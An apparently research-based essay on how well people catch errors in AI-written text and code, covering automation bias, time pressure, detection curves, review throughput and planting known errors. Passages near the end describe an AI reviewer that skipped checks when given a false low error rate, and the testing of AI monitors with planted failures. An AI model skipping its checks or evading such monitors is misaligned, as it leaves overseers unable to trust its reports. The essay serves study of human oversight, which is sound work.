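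An employer can make the same comparison with a batch that contains 100 seeded errors. One checker examines it twice, with enough time between passes to forget the details, and a colleague examines it once without seeing the results. Suppose the first checker misses 30 errors on the first pass. If that checker misses 25 of the 30 again but the colleague misses only 10, adding the colleague helps more than adding time. If each misses about 9 of the 30, slower work should do as well as a double check. If both miss 25, the employer needs better equipment, more information or someone with different training.

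## People checking AI output

The radiologists in the Swedish trial had a machine to help them check. Many people now check the machine's work instead, approving letters, medical notes or programs that an AI system has written. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Researchers measure it by giving people AI output with known errors and counting how many they let through.

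### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained an error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

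In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four errors. Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to address each error, a detection rate of 25% to 35%, and only one doctor corrected all four. With so few doctors, the rates for single errors are imprecise. If five of 20 catch an error, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%.

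Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least four others per draft changed something else but left the error in, so a clinic could not have relied on edits as proof of a careful check.

Neither account of the experiment mentions a time limit or gives reading times, which leaves too little information to place the result on a detection curve. All 20 doctors also worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of those who overlooked the blood clot would have done so even if they had written the reply themselves.

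Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine, and 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. If so, better AI could make people worse at catching the errors that remain. Two in nine drafts were faulty in this study, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that doctors would miss a larger share of the faulty drafts if only two in 900 were faulty.

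Clinicians treat drafts differently in live use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In three that recorded real use, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts, and in one of these they used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 clinicians at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts. Biro's doctors were told to review and edit every draft, which may have made them more willing to accept one.

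A clinician may ignore four drafts in five because writing a short reply can be quicker than reading a long draft, not because the clinician found anything wrong with them. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer replies. Poor drafts can also slow doctors down, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes research on 146,000 patient conversations.

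### Notes that doctors corrected

Review worked better in an emergency department in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases, presented in a different order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

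One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors removed the invented procedures, and the least experienced one left them in. This 83% detection rate comes from a single error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to almost 100%. The doctors had also written up the same patient by hand shortly before, so they could spot the splint quickly if they remembered that the patient didn't have one.

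Six other drafts left something out. The doctors' handwritten versions omitted the same item in 21 of 36 cases, and Song and colleagues infer that the missing details were unimportant. But doctors may forget the same details the AI omits. The audit compared these omissions with the handwritten notes, not the edited drafts, so it gives no detection rate for them.

Three senior doctors who did not know which notes were which rated them from 1 to 5.

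| | Handwritten notes | AI drafts before editing | AI drafts after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

Editing made the drafts shorter and, on average, slightly less correct and less complete. The differences were small, and the raters agreed only moderately, and least about correctness. Still, people who check a good draft can damage it, just as Galletta's students spoiled correct passages that a spell-checker had flagged.

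Human review also works well on dictated notes. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinicians' speech into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are the shares of notes with at least one such error, human review removed all such errors from about 88% of the faulty notes. These conditions suit a checker because most of the notes had errors and a clinician who reads back their own dictation knows what they meant to say.

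Editing time varies widely. In one simulation covered by the same review, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each AI-drafted note, more than eight times the median in Seoul. The notes and software differed, so the comparison doesn't show which pace was right.

### AI-written code

Software has the most records of people approving AI output, but few of those records show what share of errors people missed. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

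Developers who read more carefully reported such bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53). People who consider themselves careful may remember fewer of their failures, and developers who never look closely may not discover a bug. These biases work in opposite directions, so the true relationship could be weaker or stronger.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software engineers as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and swapped the labels between participants. The label made engineers look at a passage for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take as a sign that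 the engineers were no more thorough.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the engineers found. When engineers looked longer, they may therefore have found more faults, or they may only have become more doubtful about the same lines.

On GitHub, a site where developers share code, a person or an AI agent proposes a change by submitting a pull request, and someone with authority over the project merges or rejects it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that developers merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents. The median time to a decision was less than an hour for OpenAI's Codex and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot. Those times include waiting, so a 13-hour decision may involve two minutes of reading.

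Some of these changes may have had no independent check. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. The developers who gave the agents those tasks may still have read the results before submitting them.

The same paper cites research in which 22.7% of the problems that agents introduced were still present in the latest version of the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) explains how researchers can trace such problems by running software that flags suspicious code, first on each AI-written change and then on the current version, and looking for the same warning near the same lines. A reviewer may have seen a surviving problem and tolerated it, and a problem may have disappeared because somebody rewrote the file for another reason. The 22.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers miss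 or catch problems.

Bugs that surface after a change is merged are closer to escapes, the defects that a check misses. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared merged changes by agents and by people, and generally found no significant difference in how often they led to bugs. This could mean that agents' code had as many defects as people's and was reviewed equally well, or that it had fewer defects and was reviewed less well.

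*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. They found more minor problems but no more severe ones, and they saved no time. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Reviews that involved AI agents tended to reach decisions faster, but review quality did not improve.

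### How an AI error differs from a scratch

A scratch usually looks different from the surface around it, but a false sentence from a language model has the same grammar and tone as the true ones beside it, so a checker can't spot it by its style. This probably makes AI errors harder to find than the same errors in clumsy writing, but none of these experiments compared the two. AI and people also make different kinds of errors. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that code from three AI models was simpler and more repetitive than people's code but had more high-risk security flaws. Those models are now old, and newer ones may fail in other ways.

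In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a related question, whether a plausible explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing. They asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors and the rest from an online panel, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In each set of 20 judgements, the AI model GPT-4 gave the wrong answer four times. The table covers those four items, except for the times, which are averages for all 20.

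| What people saw | Tutors who were wrong | Others who were wrong | Seconds per item, tutors and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 52% | 54% | 6.7 and 7.2 |
| AI answer only | 66% | 76% | 5.9 and 6.9 |
| Answer with key phrases highlighted | 65% | 79% | 11.1 and 12.6 |
| Answer with written reasons | 75% | 80% | 10.3 and 11.9 |
| Answer with both | 72% | 84% | 11.9 and 12.1 |

The AI's wrong answer, shown without reasons, raised the error rate by 14 points for tutors and 22 for the others. Because some people judged the items without AI, this comparison isolates the effect of the advice, which Biro's experiment could not do. People made even more errors when the AI also gave written reasons, although they spent several seconds longer on each item. They probably spent much of that time reading the AI's argument, which would not have made their checks more thorough.

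The experiment also suggests that a person's errors and an AI's are not independent. Without advice, people were wrong on just over half of the items that GPT-4 got wrong. Their overall accuracy of about 70% implies that they were wrong on only about a quarter of the rest. A human check therefore caught fewer of GPT-4's errors than people's average accuracy would suggest.

Simulation studies covered by *For the record* suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to spot in AI drafts, as they are in ordinary documents and spreadsheets. Biro's results are only weak evidence for this. Five doctors noticed the missed ketoacidosis and at most seven noticed any other error, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody seems to have tested this properly with AI drafts, by stating a fact wrongly in some and leaving it out of others, then comparing how often people noticed.

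Many AI errors, such as wrong dates in a document, are impossible to spot without another source. Access to the facts may explain why the doctors in Seoul did much better than those in Biro's study, but the two groups also differed in their tasks, the errors they had to find and how well they knew the cases.

An AI system can make source documents easier to reach by citing them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that did this for people who check the paperwork in debt cases where the defendant has not responded. With the tool, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 12.8 seconds (26%) less. They were compared with people who had no AI, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the citations.

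Trust in the tool is the best-tested difference. Unlike a scratch, an AI draft comes from a system that the checker believes to be good or bad, and that belief can make them check more or less carefully. Wrong answers from GPT-4 misled people, whereas the engineers in the eye-tracking study spent longer on code that they thought an AI had written. Professional tutors followed wrong advice less than other people did, but they also overrode more of the correct advice and were less accurate overall. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that over-trust reduced checking, but its reviewer was a language model.

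### Wrong advice and a ten-second countdown

Time pressure could make automation bias worse, because accepting the machine's answer is the quickest way to finish. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. For each of 20 tissue images, the experts estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI prediction on the screen. Both times, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

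The researchers measured how far judgements were, on average, from the correct percentage. They also counted how often wrong advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. For this count, a judgement was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because 25% is the minimum required for one kind of DNA test.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
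| Average error with AI, percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements that wrong advice overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases, percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Reliance measures how far people moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first said 20%, saw a prediction of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5.

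The AI seems to have reduced the effect of time pressure. The countdown added 1.7 points to the experts' average error when they worked alone, but only 0.5 when they had the AI. The evidence is weak, because a direct test of whether the AI changed the countdown's effect was far from significant (p = 0.46), and because the experts always had the AI's help in the second round, when they had already seen the images.

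Reliance on the AI did rise significantly under the countdown. That helps when the AI is right but hurts when it is wrong, which would explain the larger errors in the overturned cases. But each column has only 19 such cases, and they vary widely, so the increase in errors could be chance.

Wrong advice overturned 38 of the 560 judgements, or about 7%. People gave in to a larger share of the wrong advice they could have resisted (the miss rate), because the 560 include many judgements in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The AI reduced the average error, but its advice moved 38 judgements to the wrong side of the 25% line and only 29 to the right side.

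Other experiments with two levels of time pressure had similar results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), some people saw the AI's advice at the start, and others saw it only after making their own first decision.

| | Wrong advice followed, no timer | Wrong advice followed, with timer | Seconds per decision, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
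| Advice at the start | 51% | 56% | 48 and 39 |
| Advice after a first decision | 37% | 42% | 65 and 56 |

The timer raised over-reliance by about five points in both groups, which is within the uncertainty of the estimates. Making people decide first lowered over-reliance by 14 points but took 17 seconds longer. Accuracy still stayed between 72% and 75% in all four cases, presumably because people who had already decided also rejected more good advice.

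Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. They estimated that the tools saved 45% of the steps developers would have needed without AI under the one-hour limit, and 31% under the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour also reused more AI output directly, and those who relied more on AI generally understood their finished program less well. The study measured how people worked and what they understood, but not how many bugs a shorter deadline adds.

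### More than two time limits

An experiment with only two time limits can show whether hurry matters, but not the shape of the detection curve. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) used limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per case. Forty-seven people in the United States predicted whether students would pass a course, based on ten facts about each student and an AI prediction. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more under these limits. They had been told that the AI was 85% accurate. In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases where they expected people to know better.

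People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the AI on about 10% of the other cases regardless of the time limit, so the extra time did not simply make them disagree more often overall. The improvement from the extra 15 seconds is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

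If people searched at random, someone who finds 48% of errors in 10 seconds should find about 80% in 25, which is a steeper rise than the one observed. One reason for the shortfall may be that people did not use all their time, since only 15 of the 47 said they frequently did. Another possible reason is that all ten facts were in view from the start, so the task was mostly judgement, which extra time helps less than search.

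The planted errors were also easier to catch than the AI's own, as critics have said of planted software defects. The predictions people saw were right in 21 of the 36 cases (58%). Eight of the 15 wrong ones were planted reversals, so the AI itself made seven mistakes in the other 28 cases. People disagreed with the AI in only about three of those 28, so they caught at most about 40% of its own mistakes.

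*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) used five viewing times and far more people. Visitors to a website judged whether each picture was a real photograph. They recognised 72% of the AI images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after 20. Accuracy on real photographs rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds and then levelled off. By the usual formula, d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, rose from about 1.2 at one second to 1.5 at five, so people were not just becoming more suspicious.

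Extra viewing time helped more with some flaws than others. When viewers had unlimited time instead of one second, accuracy improved by 18% for images with objects that could not work, such as a tennis racket with slack strings, and by 11% for those with distorted bodies or an artificial style. A strange hand is visible at a glance, while noticing the problem with the racket requires some thought about how rackets work. But deciding whether an image came from an AI is a different task from finding the errors in it, because one obvious flaw is enough to identify an AI image.

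For text, the only timing data come from people who chose how long to take. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people who spent more than 34 seconds on a piece of content judged correctly whether it was true 74% of the time, compared with 67% for quicker answers. This difference may be because the slower readers were more careful people or because the content differed.

Nobody seems to have given people AI-written text or code with known errors and varied the time per item across several levels. Suitable test material would not be hard to make. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes correct AI-written code, has the model add a realistic bug, and keeps the result only if it still runs but fails a hidden test. They used it to teach 917 programming students to repair code. The students could run the tests and see the program fail,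 so the results show how well they fixed bugs they already knew about. Researchers could use the same system to measure how many bugs people find if they hid the test results and set a different time limit for each group.

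## Can the curves give a throughput limit?

Without measurements of how many errors people find in AI-written text or code at several speeds, we have to calculate a throughput limit for that work. The half-detection throughput depends on the search time constant τ, the ceiling P and the handling time h, which is the time spent on each item apart from searching.

### The calculation

The random-search curve with a ceiling gives the time t needed to find half of the defects in three steps:

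1. Half of the defects means P × (1 − exp(−t/τ)) = 0.5.
2. Rearranging gives exp(−t/τ) = (P − 0.5) ÷ P.
3. Taking logarithms gives t = τ × ln(P ÷ (P − 0.5)).

Each item takes h + t seconds, so

half-detection throughput = 3,600 ÷ (h + t) items an hour

If τ is 60 seconds, P is 80% and h is 10 seconds, the checker has to search for 59 seconds, and the limit is 52 items an hour. The table shows how the limit changes with τ and P when h stays at 10 seconds. All of these values are hypothetical.

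| τ | P | Half-detection throughput, items an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 80% | 122 |
| 60 seconds | 80% | 52 |
| 180 seconds | 80% | 19 |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 70 |
| 60 seconds | 70% | 42 |
| 60 seconds | 55% | 23 |
| 60 seconds | 50% or less | None |

An employer who knows only that τ lies between 20 seconds and three minutes could set the limit anywhere from 19 to 122 items an hour. A small error in P matters most when P is close to 50%. At 55%, the checker can still find half of the defects by slowing to 23 items an hour, but at 50% the checker can't do so at any speed. Handling time matters mainly in quick jobs. Leaving it out would raise the limit from 122 to 184 when τ is 20 seconds, but only from 19 to 20 when τ is three minutes.

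### What each field can supply

Few studies provide all three numbers. The limits below come from each field's measurements and fitted curves, and "missing" means that the studies covered here give no usable value.

| Field | τ | P | h | Half-detection throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel bars | 1.45 minutes | 100%, by assumption | 1.33 minutes | 26 bars an hour |
| Oranges, team of four | 13 minutes per 1,000 for serious defects, 37 for slight ones | 100%, by assumption | Missing | 11,000 an hour for serious defects, about 2,500 for slight ones |
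| Microchips | No single value fits | About 83% | Missing | Over twice the normal pace for all flaws, below normal for the hardest kind |
| Luggage | Measurable | Measurable | Measurable | No general figure |
| CT scans | About half the normal reading time, if P is 100% and h is zero | Missing | Missing | Nearly three times normal speed |
| Proofreading | Missing | Missing | Missing | Unknown |
| Software code | Missing | Missing | Missing | 140 to 180 lines an hour, from a straight-line fit |
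| Prescriptions | Missing | Missing | Missing | Unknown |
| Audits | Missing | Missing | Missing | Unknown |
| Patents | Missing | Missing | Missing | Unknown |
| AI output | Missing | Missing | Missing | Just over 300 cases an hour in one experiment |

The steel bar job is the only one with fitted values for both τ and h. One limit per job may not be enough, since the same orange sorters at the same conveyor have a limit for serious defects more than four times as high as their limit for slight ones. The limit for slight defects lies outside the range of speeds that Pasternak and colleagues tested.

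Data on luggage screening could probably supply all three numbers. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger tested a model with separate search and decision stages on performance data from 416 airport screeners. *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening* examines how training affects the two kinds of time. Any resulting limit would apply to screeners with that training and that mix of threats.

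The figure for AI output comes from the experiment on predicting whether students would pass a course. A straight line between the detection rates at 10 and 25 seconds reaches 50% at about 12 seconds. But the limit may be much lower, or may not exist, for the AI's own mistakes, because people caught fewer of them than of the planted ones.

Research on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, gives other reasons to expect a low ceiling. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious sign. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. More time helps the first group only if they use it to run better checks, and it may not help the second group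 at all.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The display seems to have reduced τ without raising P. That would raise the half-detection throughput if P were above 50%, and make no difference otherwise.

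More studies of this kind may not fill the gaps in the table. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that experiments on overseeing AI mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. An experiment that measures trust or viewing time, for example, cannot produce a detection curve.

### How much checking is worthwhile

A half-detection throughput does not show whether catching half of the errors is enough or worth the time. *Counting the Bandages*, published in October 2026 by independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo, examines when checking is worthwhile. In his model, a worker receives an AI draft that contains a defect with probability q and searches it for t minutes. If the worker finds the defect, repairing it takes R minutes. If the worker misses it, somebody later loses c minutes. The worker knows q and wants to minimize the expected total time.

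As in the cost calculation for patent examiners, checking is worthwhile only if defects are common enough. Here q has to be above a break-even rate:

break-even rate = τ ÷ (c − R)

Above that rate, the best checking time is τ × ln(q ÷ break-even rate), and the escape rate again stays constant as q changes, this time equal to the break-even rate. In Lijo's example, τ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed defect takes up 10 hours, so the break-even rate is 0.85%.

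| AI drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Defects found | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As the share of the AI's drafts that are faulty falls from 30% to 1%, the work gets faster, but just as many faulty drafts reach the customer. That number starts to fall only when the AI is so accurate that its drafts are not worth checking. In this example, the best checking time is below the half-detection time once fewer than 1.7% of drafts are faulty, so a worker who misses most of the errors at that point may be spending time sensibly.

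An employer that bears only part of the loss from a miss again has reason to stop checking sooner. If it bears 60 of the 600 minutes lost, its break-even rate is 10%. Workers also need to know the AI's error rate on their own kind of task. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.85% would require checking 352 drafts and finding no errors.

Someone who trusts the AI too much works faster and lets more errors through. Suppose a worker in the example thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is, but still does some checking. They save about 12 minutes per draft but let through ten times as many defects. When the harm from those defects is converted to minutes, the worker has a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. A worker who thinks the AI is a tenth as reliable as it is loses only 7 minutes, so it is safer to be too suspicious.

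The constant escape rate depends on the exponential curve and on the worker choosing a checking time in advance. If the worker stops at the first defect, the escape rate falls from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are faulty to 0.60% when 30% are. The conclusion about over-trust holds whatever the curve. More search never lowers the chance of finding a defect, so believing that errors are rarer cannot make it worthwhile to check for longer.

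### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the predictions on AI reviewers, not people. One AI model checked short briefs that other AI models had drafted from company accounts. Each brief gave nine figures, and each faulty brief had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up any line of the accounts. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty.

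When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At a 2% error rate, it made no lookups in about three-quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked all nine figures, and no errors got through because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error. The model's exponential search, by contrast, never reaches 100% detection.

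In the over-trust test, 30% of the briefs were faulty, but the instructions said 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in nine. When it knew the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer's errors caused 135 minutes of damage per brief, while the reduced checking saved 21 minutes. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped, because the reviewer often called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

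The experiment shows that a wrong belief about error rates can make a checker faster and worse. But the reviewer had explicit costs to work from, which people checking AI drafts seldom have. The experiment also cannot show whether people would switch so abruptly between checking everything and checking nothing.

### When other work is waiting

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add a queue to a similar model. A reviewer who spends another minute on one draft delays every draft waiting behind it, so an extra minute causes more total delay when the queue is longer. The best response is to pass more drafts unchecked and spend less time on the rest. Errors that get through return as extra work for the same team and lengthen the queue again.

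In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, τ is half an hour, and the reviewer glances at each draft to estimate its risk before deciding whether to check it. The researchers then make risky drafts more common without changing the number of drafts. Congestion triples the cost of the reviewer's time. The reviewer used to check any draft with more than an 11% chance of containing an error, but now checks only those above 33%.

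For a draft with a 50% chance of an error, by their formula, the best review time falls from 46 minutes to 13, and the chance of catching the error, if there is one, falls from 79% to 34%. The reviewer is then working above the half-detection throughput for that draft, even though nobody has set a quota or a deadline. The remedy would be a shorter queue, but a manager who saw the result might blame carelessness and order more training.

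The researchers chose the numbers for illustration and did not test the model on reviewers' records. Real reviewers may not know how much delay each minute causes. The equation for missed errors allows for some that no amount of review would catch, which puts the ceiling on accuracy below 100%, but its values still have to be measured. *Design and analysis of a two-stage security screening and inspection system* also depends on measured values. It calculates how many airport inspectors to employ and how fast the first stage should work, assuming that the speed-accuracy curve is already known.

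Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit for a whole institution as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. Naito presents this as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The half-detection calculation can give a minimum for L, but a low one, because a proper review should find more than half of the errors.

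Suppose a team has 100 hours a week, with τ at 60 seconds, P at 80% and h at 10 seconds. Finding half of the defects in the items it reads takes 69 seconds per item, so the team can read about 5,200 items. If 10,000 items arrive and 2% are defective, it will miss nearly three-quarters of the 200 defects whether it reads every item or keeps to 69 seconds. It can spend 36 seconds on every item and find 56 defects, or spend 69 seconds per item, leave almost half of the items unread and find 52.

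*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) uses the second option as its model of scientific peer review. Reviewers verify every claim until the work exceeds their capacity, and then the share they verify equals capacity divided by workload. Overload is easy to see in this model because some claims have no review. When reviewers instead hurry through everything, the extra misses stay hidden because every item has a record of a check.

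Naito calculates that hiring enough reviewers to double capacity would postpone the overload by only 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. The proposed remedy is to limit how much work enters review, using easily counted features such as page count. That keeps V × L below C, but somebody still has to find out how long a proper review takes.

### Rarer errors and the prevalence effect

In Lijo's model, a lower error rate affects only how long a well-informed worker searches. In the experiments on rare targets, people also became less willing to call something a target. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes could therefore reduce the share of its errors that people catch, even if they spend the same time on each item. Lowering the ceiling P is one way to represent this.

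If P falls from 80% to 70% because errors have become rare, the half-detection throughput in the original example drops from 52 items an hour to 42. A team that stays at 52 finds 44% of the errors instead of 50%. The public is still much better off if the AI's error rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, because the escape rate falls from 5% to 0.56%. But if the better AI also produces ten times as many items and the employer hires enough checkers to keep up, the number of escaped errors rises by about an eighth.

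The 70% is a guess, and the true effect could be larger. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average. Each image showed a single cell, so the difficulty was mostly in judging it, and working more slowly might not have brought the miss rate below half.

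When seven students judged each image and the majority decided, the group missed more cancerous cells than a typical individual, because most of the students were wrong about many of the same images.

Lijo's experiment included no faulty briefs at a 2% error rate and only one at 5%, so we still have no measurement of how people's miss rates change as AI errors become rarer. A throughput limit calculated from today's systems could therefore be too high for future ones.

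### Measuring the limit directly

An employer could avoid most of these assumptions by planting known errors in AI output, giving checkers different amounts of time and counting the errors they find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) called on AI companies to report how reliably their human reviewers detect problems. It describes how Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, has tested AI monitors by planting failures in records of AI agents' work, and the same records could be used to test people.

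The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. For a detection rate near 50%, a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points requires

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² = 96 errors at each speed

With τ at 60 seconds, P at 80% and h at 10 seconds, checkers find 60% of the errors at 39 items an hour and 40% at 70 items an hour, so a test with 96 errors, which has a margin of 10 points, could put the limit anywhere between those speeds. Halving the margin to 5 points takes 384 errors and narrows the range to 45 to 60 items an hour. The formula assumes that each result is independent, so the errors should be spread over many checkers and many kinds of mistake.

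An employer who wants only the limit can test two or three speeds near it. Estimating τ, P and h separately takes at least three speeds, one of them very slow, and testing whether the curve fits takes a fourth. The clock should stop while checkers write up what they have found, and the employer should also count false alarms.

Drury and Forsman's shortcut of letting people search until they find the target would need fewer items, but it may not suit hurried work. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005) reports that the mean time to find a target is shorter when people have a time limit. This could be partly because a deadline cuts off the slowest finds, but people may also search differently when they know time is short. Testing people at the actual pace of the work avoids this problem.

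A short test, such as 20 minutes in the morning, could still make the limit look too high because it would miss changes in performance over several hours. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues asked certified screeners to inspect X-ray images for four hours or 1,000 images. In the last hour, the screeners found fewer threats, raised fewer false alarms and gave up searching sooner than in the first.

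### How planted errors affect the result

Planting enough errors makes errors more common. If the AI makes a mistake in 1% of items and the employer plants errors at that same rate, 96 planted errors take 9,600 items. At 69 seconds each, that is 184 hours of checking to test one speed. Planting errors in 10% of items cuts this to 18 hours, but checkers then see errors about ten times as often as in their normal work and will probably miss fewer of them.

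Epping and colleagues measured this kind of change on a commercial platform where people label medical images for prize money. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of those whether they were right. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the other images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of them among the other images but raised more false alarms. People had no time limit, so the drop in misses did not depend on slowing them down.

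That makes planted errors useful as a remedy but harder to use for measurement. If an employer tests checkers with many planted errors and then stops planting them, the checkers' miss rate may rise above the measured one. Continuing to plant errors at the same rate during ordinary work would keep the measurement relevant, but the employer would have to pay for the extra checking and remove every planted error before the work reaches a customer.

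Airports already do this with images of fictional weapons and bombs. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, where software had added threats to 2.9% of bags. The data covered 1.2 million of these images and 728 screeners. The airport also sent people through security with real forbidden objects, which let the researchers compare the two tests.

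Screeners who found more of the projected threats also found more of the real objects in covert tests, so the images are a fair guide to who performs well. Each screener had to see about 100 images for comparisons between individuals to meet the usual minimum for reliability, and several hundred for decisions that could affect someone's job. But screeners found around 90% of the projected threats and only 79% of the real objects. The two tests may have differed in their mix of threats and difficulty. Still, an earlier study found that about a third of the projected images at one airport looked unrealistic, and screeners may also recognise images they have seen before.

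A gap of that size, from 90% to 79%, cuts the odds of detection by more than half. If the same ratio applied to AI output, checkers who found half of the planted errors would find only about 30% of the real ones. To find half of the real errors, they would need to find about 70% of the planted ones, which would lower the speed limit in the original example from 52 items an hour to 27.

More realistic errors would reduce this gap. An employer could reuse mistakes that its AI system has made, including ones that checkers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in AI-generated research work and whether people discovered it during review, after review or once the work was in use. Such records would supply test material, though they leave out defects that nobody has discovered. A batch of only errors that earlier reviewers missed would have the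 opposite bias from the airport images, because those errors are probably harder to find than most. The employer would get a more representative set of errors by having experts spend much longer than usual checking a random sample of AI output.
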